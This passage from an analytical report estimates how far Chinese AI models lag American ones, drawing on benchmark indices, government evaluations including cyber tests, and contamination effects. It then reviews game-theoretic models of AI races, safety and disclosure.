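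This effect doesn't explain why the score gap grew from 3.0 points with R1 to 8.2 with Qwen3.7-Max. The American rate was roughly constant over that period, and the lag in months also grew. By this index, Chinese developers lost ground in 2025, the year their models were first widely described as level with American ones.

### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI also tracks how far the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. Its October 2025 analysis estimated an average lag of about 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% range of 1.1 to 5.3) and a score gap of about seven points. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points.

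The four-month lag for open models and the older seven-month lag for China measure different things and are based on different rules for a tie, so the difference between them doesn't show that China gained three months. The 2026 analysis counts an open model as having caught up with an older one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the random refits, which is a lenient test. According to Epoch AI, the lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to be strictly higher.

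Chinese models and open models are also different groups, although Epoch AI notes that they overlap so much that the US–China and open–closed comparisons often give similar results. For a week in spring 2026, the best Chinese model on the index was Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a service. Some strong open models have been American. In the summer of 2024, there was no open–closed gap because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, but the best Chinese model in the index was almost five points behind.

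Epoch AI says its open-weight estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because the index can't score the models that leading closed labs hold back. Both reasons also apply to estimates for China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a gap of eight months from its own testing.

### Artificial Analysis's index

News reports often cite a different composite, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is a weighted average of about ten tests that emphasizes economically useful work. The company replaces tests as models master them, and each replacement changes the scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at the model's launch on 9 June 2026. A week later, the model scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index.

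The table lists the best Chinese open-weight model each time, since a closed Chinese model may have scored higher on some dates.

| Date | Index version | Leading American model | Best Chinese open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | not stated, ten tests | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | GLM-5, 50 | 3 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
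| Later in June 2026 | not stated, scores match 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July 2026 | not stated, scores match 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| August 2026 | not stated, nine tests | Claude Opus 5, 63 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 60 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| Late November 2026 | not stated | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

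The figures for early 2026 come from *GLM-5 Scales Up*, the score for GLM-5.2 from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and the August figures from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis published the July scores. The June and July rows are comparable, and they support the ECI's picture of a rapid catch-up in mid-2026, with the gap shrinking from 16 points to three in a month. However, Fable 5 was switched off for part of June. Measured from Claude Opus 4.8, the best model available in mid-June, the gap was 12 points before GLM-5.2 and five after it.

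Most of the apparent widening between August and September came from the change of tests. Claude Opus 5 was three points ahead of Kimi K3 in August and seven ahead on version 4.3, although neither model was new. New American models added the last two points of the nine-point gap. According to a copy of the announcement kept by The Code, version 4.3 added, among other changes, 657 office tasks, such as handling records in simulated versions of Gmail and Salesforce. Those tasks are private, so Chinese developers' weaker results on private tests may explain part of the drop.

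It is harder to say how much of the November gap was real. Between September and November, the top American score rose by 12 points and the top Chinese score by three. Tom's Hardware, which reported the November scores, mentions another recent change of method and gives the example of Omniscience, a test of whether models invent facts. That test was already part of the index in June, so it can't be the whole explanation. A November score for a model from the September list would show how far the scale had moved, but Tom's Hardware doesn't give one.

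Tom's Hardware also reports that Epoch AI puts the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. The figure appears in a passage about cybersecurity, for which Epoch AI has a separate index, so it may apply only to that field.

Even an 18-point gap may not mean a long delay. If the November scores were on the same scale as version 4.3, K3.1 Pro's 47 points would equal the September score of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. The oldest American model with a higher score would be Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. On that assumption, K3.1 Pro was about five and a half months behind in late November, roughly a month more than K3 was in July when measured the same way on the ECI.

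## Government and held-out tests

American government tests put Chinese models further behind than the developers' own figures do. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish put it about two months behind. The measured gap depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the questions. Tveit Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. In cybersecurity the lag had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026, but the leading American models still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on one test.

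### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on seven public and two held-out benchmarks across five domains. CAISI built one of the held-out tests, PortBench, which gives a model a working command-line program and asks it to write the same program in another language. Hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract reasoning tasks from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation calls the set "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen the tasks.

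| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | held-out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
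| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined rating | mixed | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

In mathematics V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5, and in the natural sciences within six. On the two held-out tests and the cyber test it trailed by 33 to 39 points. (Its cyber score is an estimate from part of the test.)

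Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the cyber test is public. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate the best models. All three draw on competitions for high-school students, and every model in the table solved at least 92% of the problems. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which is much harder and mostly secret, Chinese open-weight models lagged by about seven months, according to the news site Aigazine.

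DeepSeek's technical report presents V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's science and mathematics scores support the comparison with Opus 4.6, since V4 Pro beat it on four of those five tests. On CAISI's other four benchmarks, V4 Pro was 5 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6.

### From scores to months

CAISI's combined rating uses item response theory, like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but in a simpler form and on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

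P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI's version weights the five domains equally. Unlike the ECI, it does not estimate how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

CAISI stretches the ability scale so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, the odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were higher by a factor of:

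3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are between about 10 and 16 times V4 Pro's if the errors are independent. CAISI later described the same scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which gives a factor of 14 and differs from the figures above only because of rounding.

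The scores on any one benchmark suggest a smaller advantage. On the cyber test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro scored 32%, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times as high. But a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, and tasks that both models solve or both fail bring their overall scores closer together.

CAISI estimated the lag by matching V4 Pro to an American model of about the same ability, GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries show a similar gap, so the result does not depend on V4 Pro alone. However, the estimate averages over very unequal abilities. The lag is barely noticeable in competition mathematics, but at rewriting programs V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model that scored 41% on PortBench.

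### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI had found the same uneven profile in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, though it did not estimate the lag in months. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and so about six months behind. But on PortBench, the hardest test to train for, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, slightly below V4 Pro's 43.8% and far below GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Chinese models had made no measurable progress on that test between April and June.

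The fall in the gap from eight months to six is also hard to interpret because CAISI changed its tests. The July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and add ExploitBench, a public cyber test on which GLM-5.2 did badly. Z.ai had placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

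### Objections to CAISI's figures

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks for unfairness or rerun them, but if CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through commercial cloud services, so the questions it sent to the American models passed through systems outside its control. This gave American developers, but not Chinese ones, an opportunity to train on the questions, though nothing suggests that any of them did.

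Small choices in the set-up can matter as much as the questions. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than that between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's choice here favoured the Chinese model. CAISI also used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to make sure it was running the models properly.

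CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise, because it gives little idea of how far V4 Pro undercuts the large American models that DeepSeek names as its rivals. CAISI compared V4 Pro only with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model it found that was neither much weaker on public tests nor much more expensive per token (the unit of text by which companies charge). That choice suits a buyer looking for the cheapest American alternative. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5. The two models performed about equally well on AISI's short cyber tasks, but V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

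CAISI also has a national interest in the result. Its parent department decides which chips American companies may sell to China and, since November 2026, how much computing power Chinese companies may rent abroad. But it isn't obvious which result the department would prefer, because a wide gap would suggest that its controls are working and a narrow one would help justify tighter controls.

CAISI responds to the charge of selective testing by saying that it fixed its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This would prevent it from dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but the suite could still have favored American models from the start, and CAISI can still choose what to publish. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate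 their answers. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking had measured how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 did not.

### Public and private questions

The best check on CAISI's figure is a study by Tveit Ihle, done outside government. He used nine public and eight private benchmarks and published the data and code. He set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

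The comparison used about 110 such gaps. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around R1's release and had grown by spring 2026. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference after July 2024.

These averages somewhat overstate how far behind a new model is, because one release can close several old gaps at once. Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although the model was less than ten months behind. The method treats public and private tests alike, so this overstatement can't explain why one lag is almost twice the other.

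The most likely cause is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A developer can also train on practice tasks that closely resemble the test, without using the questions themselves. Interconnects presumes that Chinese labs concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to always appear close behind the best closed models, but calls it naive to attribute their success to this alone.

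Two flaws in the data could have widened the difference. First, independent testers ran the private benchmarks, but several public ones rely on scores that developers reported themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, every mark that an open model was first to reach rests on a self-reported score. Some of the apparent advantage on public tests may therefore come from developers testing their own models. Second, all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like a weakness on private tests.

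Other problems could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Faulty hosting is unlikely to be the main cause of the lag, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and still found large gaps on both held-out tests.

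WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems run by Tveit Ihle, has a longer record. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that by August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview's release, open models had not caught up with the o1 generation on this benchmark. Tveit Ihle suspects that the lag is even longer on real work, because closed labs have more business customers and get more feedback from them, but he calls this speculation.

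### Cybersecurity

Governments have a particular reason to measure the lag in cybersecurity. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have an equally capable open one.

In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On longer exercises in simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives these exercises less weight because it has fewer of them. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, so the four-month figure is weak evidence of the lag on the hardest work.

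CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Another study measured models by how long their tasks take human professionals. It put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4 AI's summary of Jack Clark's newsletter. The non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only "a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

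All these figures leave out the newest American advances, which no Chinese model had yet matched. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat these jumps.

Kimi K3 did not match the leading models in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it jointly, and The Decoder reports the exact ExploitBench scores.

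| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, tasks completed to the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | not given | 20 on average |
| Simulated network, steps completed on average, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, full completions in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

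Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models behind the 76.2% score. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment earlier that month, Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% on the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%. K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed leaders but only about nine behind GPT-5.5. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two assessments. In Moonshot's published results, by contrast, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, by scaling01's count.

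The practical gap for a malicious user is smaller than the scores suggest, because the institutes tested the American models with some safeguards off that are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not block any of the tasks. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

This appears to be the latest published government test of a Chinese model, and Chinese developers have since released stronger models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists software security among the model's strengths. For GLM-5.3, the only estimate of the gap in months is the six to seven months that Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch AI, probably from its cyber index. This can't be the time between releases, because GLM-5.3 came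 out before Claude Opus 5.5, the American model in that comparison. It is presumably a difference in scores converted into months.

Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, as Qian observes, but a November 2026 test was an exception. The Israeli company A Security built simulated websites with planted flaws and ran its own flaw-finding system on them with different models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The other American models did no better. Each site had 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw per site. The test included no Anthropic model, and safeguards may have held back the commercial American ones. Still, no model could have trained on the sites, so contamination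 doesn't explain the result.

### The estimates side by side

The table also includes a calculation from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index. Estimates marked "ECI" are based on Epoch AI's index, and the two ECI estimates for individual models use each model's distance from the index's American trend line.

| Source | Date or period | Models measured | Domain | Type of test | Lag in months |
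|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as interpreted by CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro | general | developer's selection | 2 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | open-weight | general | ECI | 3 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | open-weight | general | ECI | 4 |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | open-weight | general | not stated | 3–6 |
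| Tveit Ihle | spring 2026 | open-weight | general | public | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI's scores | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | general | ECI | 5.1 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | four domains | public and one held-out | 6 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | best Chinese | general | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro | five domains | public and two held-out | 8 |
| Epoch AI's scores | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | ECI | 8.6 |
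| Tveit Ihle | spring 2026 | open-weight | general | private | 8–10 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese | general | projection, no test | up to 9 |
| Epoch AI, via Aigazine | about early 2026 | Chinese open-weight | mathematics | mostly private | 7 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | open-weight | cyber | in-house | 6–10 |
| 4o4 AI | early 2026 | GLM-5 | cyber | public and new tasks | 5.7 |
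| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | cyber | in-house | 4–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | public | 4 |
| SaferAI, via The Next Web | mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber and biology | not stated | "a few" |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | probably cyber | probably Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's general lag behind American models are 3.4, 6 and 8.6 months. They cover the same model and are dated only weeks apart, so the differences must come from how the lag was measured. Each source uses a different mix of tests, and a small change in score can match GLM-5.2 to an American model released months earlier or later. CAISI's estimate of 6 months is below even the low end of the ECI estimate's margin of error.

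Whether the test questions are public has the clearest effect on the measured lag. Tveit Ihle applied one method to public and private tests and found almost twice the lag on the private ones. The result also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another, as it did in Epoch AI's estimate for open models.

The gap also varies by domain, though not always in the same direction. R1 was almost level with the best American models on Arena, but it solved only 16.7% of Cybench's tasks in CAISI's results. Users could therefore like R1 as much as o1 during a period when AISI was measuring cyber lags of six to ten months. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity than overall on CAISI's tests, at four months compared with six.

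Some of the variation is real change over time. Tveit Ihle's finding of a growing lag only covers the period up to spring 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it is compatible with the recovery in the ECI that summer. The longest lags estimated from private tests, seven months in mathematics and eight to ten months in general, also predate K3. These figures are the hardest for a developer to inflate, but they can't show whether Chinese models have caught up since.

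## Formal models of technology races

Mathematical models partly support the claim that a smaller lead makes developers take more risks, but the result depends on the models' assumptions. In the simplest model, the leading team's safety falls in direct proportion as its lead shrinks. That model also implies that a small lead makes safety rules more burdensome if they bind only one side and more valuable if they bind both. In other models, a close race can be safer, for example when developers can wait until they understand a technology better.

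### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

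A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s₁. The follower then has two options:

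- It can win by taking fewer precautions. To make up for the leader's head start, it must choose a safety level just below s₁ − Δ, so winning is worth about s₁ − Δ.
- It can accept defeat, which is worth s₁(1 − e): the chance that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value of a rival's success.

Cutting corners pays if s₁ − Δ is greater than s₁(1 − e), which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking this is therefore:

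s₁ = Δ/e (at most 1)

Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula without the intermediate steps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later derived it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

| Enmity *e* | Lead Δ | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 85% |
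| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 70% |

Halving the lead alone raises the risk, but halving both the lead and enmity leaves it unchanged. Only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to cut corners.

A lead of 0.3 means the follower would have to give up 0.3 more safety than the leader to draw level. Months and benchmark points don't convert to these units at any fixed rate, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not how dangerous a five-month lag is.

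### A safety rule for the leader alone

Armstrong and colleagues do not model regulation, but it is easy to add. In the first row of the table, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If its government required 0.5, a follower not bound by that rule could win with a safety level just below 0.2. The risk of disaster would rise from 70% to about 80%, and the leader would lose the race.

If the government set a stricter requirement of 0.9, the follower could win with just under 0.6, and the risk would fall to about 40%. The leader would still lose, however, so it would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

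A rule that requires Δ/e or less does not disadvantage the leader, because the leader would choose Δ/e anyway. As the lead shrinks, the leader can accept a narrower range of rules without losing. This formalizes the argument that a narrow lead makes developers and their governments resist regulation. The result depends on all of the model's assumptions, including that no rule restrains the rival.

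### What the teams know about each other

The paper's most surprising result is about information. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than willingness to take risks. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk if e = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
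| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In this model, a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If teams do know their own capabilities, whether it is safer for them to know each other's too depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. When teams know only their own capabilities, only the weak ones take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are also weak. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, two strong teams that are nearly equal will both cut corners on safety.

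This result is easy to misapply to current debates about disclosure because it concerns only information about how good each team is at building AI, which a company reveals through benchmark scores or early demonstrations. It doesn't cover incident reports, safety methods or the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. It also doesn't cover publishing a technique that a rival can copy, since that would change the rival's capability as well as what the teams know.

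Emery-Xu and his co-authors showed that the result also depends on luck. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. In theirs, the higher score only makes winning more likely:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here *d* is a team's lead in score, after subtracting safety, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.3 about 86%. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6. A team is less tempted to cut corners if doing so may not decide the race, or if it knows that its rival is far behind or far ahead. When capabilities are public, close rivals still take the most risks, but they take fewer as luck becomes more important.

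Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile numbers and kept the real ones secret. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

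The other two cases are South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is only one case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information, so the cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The missile race does show that a government can speed up because it wrongly believes it is behind.

None of these models shows whether a developer facing a close rival will publish less, because they treat what the teams know as given. Older work on arms races addresses concealment more directly. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, Kydd (2000) found that states thought to be weak tend to arm in private, and Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) found that states prefer to hide their capabilities to strengthen their bargaining position, even when this makes war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)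 argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder, but it offers no formal model. The theoretical case that a smaller gap reduces disclosure is therefore weaker than the case that it reduces safety.

### When a follower is more dangerous than an equal

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait before using a dangerous technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a chance of moving up a level in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. A state can deploy the technology without risking a disaster only at the highest level of knowledge.

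In this model, a follower can build only a crude version of the technology, at high risk. It will take that risk if it badly wants to avoid losing and the crude version has a fair chance of winning. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the follower can build an equally powerful version more safely. If the follower is less concerned about losing, or the crude version is unlikely to work, it waits. In that case, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the follower now has something worth deploying.

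Whether a closer race is riskier depends on how much the follower minds losing and on whether it can win from behind. When the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports the common fear that a narrow gap raises risk. Where the model has more than one equilibrium, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so those results are a best case.

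The paper also finds that safety research can backfire. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Above that level, they can settle on a more cautious equilibrium. A modest safety improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety findings until they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. This argues against some disclosure more directly than *Racing to the precipice* does, because it concerns safety knowledge itself.

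*To regulate or not* (2019), a model by Han and co-authors, focuses on the length of the race rather than the lead. Developers need a certain number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field. Those who follow safety procedures bear a cost and move more slowly, while those who ignore them risk a setback to themselves. The model treats short and long races separately. In such a model, regulation helps when ignoring safety benefits the developer but leaves society worse off. If the developer's own expected losses are large enough, it has reason to be careful without a rule.

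### Seeing a rival slow down

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole published an early model of patent races in 1983. Firms in the model watch and respond to each other's progress, and a firm that falls behind may become discouraged. How hard they compete therefore depends on whether the follower can still leapfrog the leader. The model does not include a disaster that would harm all the firms, so a close race makes competition more intense but not more dangerous.

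*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of a disaster to the race. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

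The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the formulas give the following ranges:

| Effective hazard | General condition | Result for the two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable, permanent pacing is not |
| 0.5 to 1 | between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can be stable |
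| Above 1 | above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable, constant racing is not |

In the middle range, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead. If the follower will keep racing, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5%. If the leader expects the follower to slow down as well, it can let the follower catch up, and both then pace themselves and stay safe.

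Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the opposite of the result in *Racing to the precipice*. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so knowing that a rival is close can only change how many precautions it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when its rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. If each firm can hide new capabilities for a time *L*, it can gain a secret lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, that lead is three months of full-speed development. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

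Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging. It assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. The race ends at a definite point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms learn this slowly, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

Faster detection can do harm if the firms don't trust each other. In one example, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and expects an irrational rival never to stop. Both might still stop at an agreed moment if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If news arrives faster, each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. The parameters are invented, but the example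 shows how partial transparency could be worse than either very little or a great deal.

### The case that near-equality favours agreement

The 2013 model also gives a reason to expect close rivals to value a joint rule. If a binding agreement requires complete safety from both teams, the more capable team still wins and there is no disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the agreement raises the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. With a lead of only 0.15, it raises the leader's payoff from 0.3 to 1 and the follower's from 0.15 to 0.5. Both teams gain more when they are close because the race they avoid would have been more dangerous.

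The follower also has more reason to cheat when the lead is smaller. If it secretly takes fewer precautions, it can win with a safety level of almost 0.7 when the lead is 0.3, and almost 0.85 when the lead is 0.15. If it keeps the agreement, it gets 0.5 in both cases. A closer race therefore increases both the value of an agreement and the need to verify it. A follower with an enmity of 1 gains nothing from a safe race it is bound to lose.

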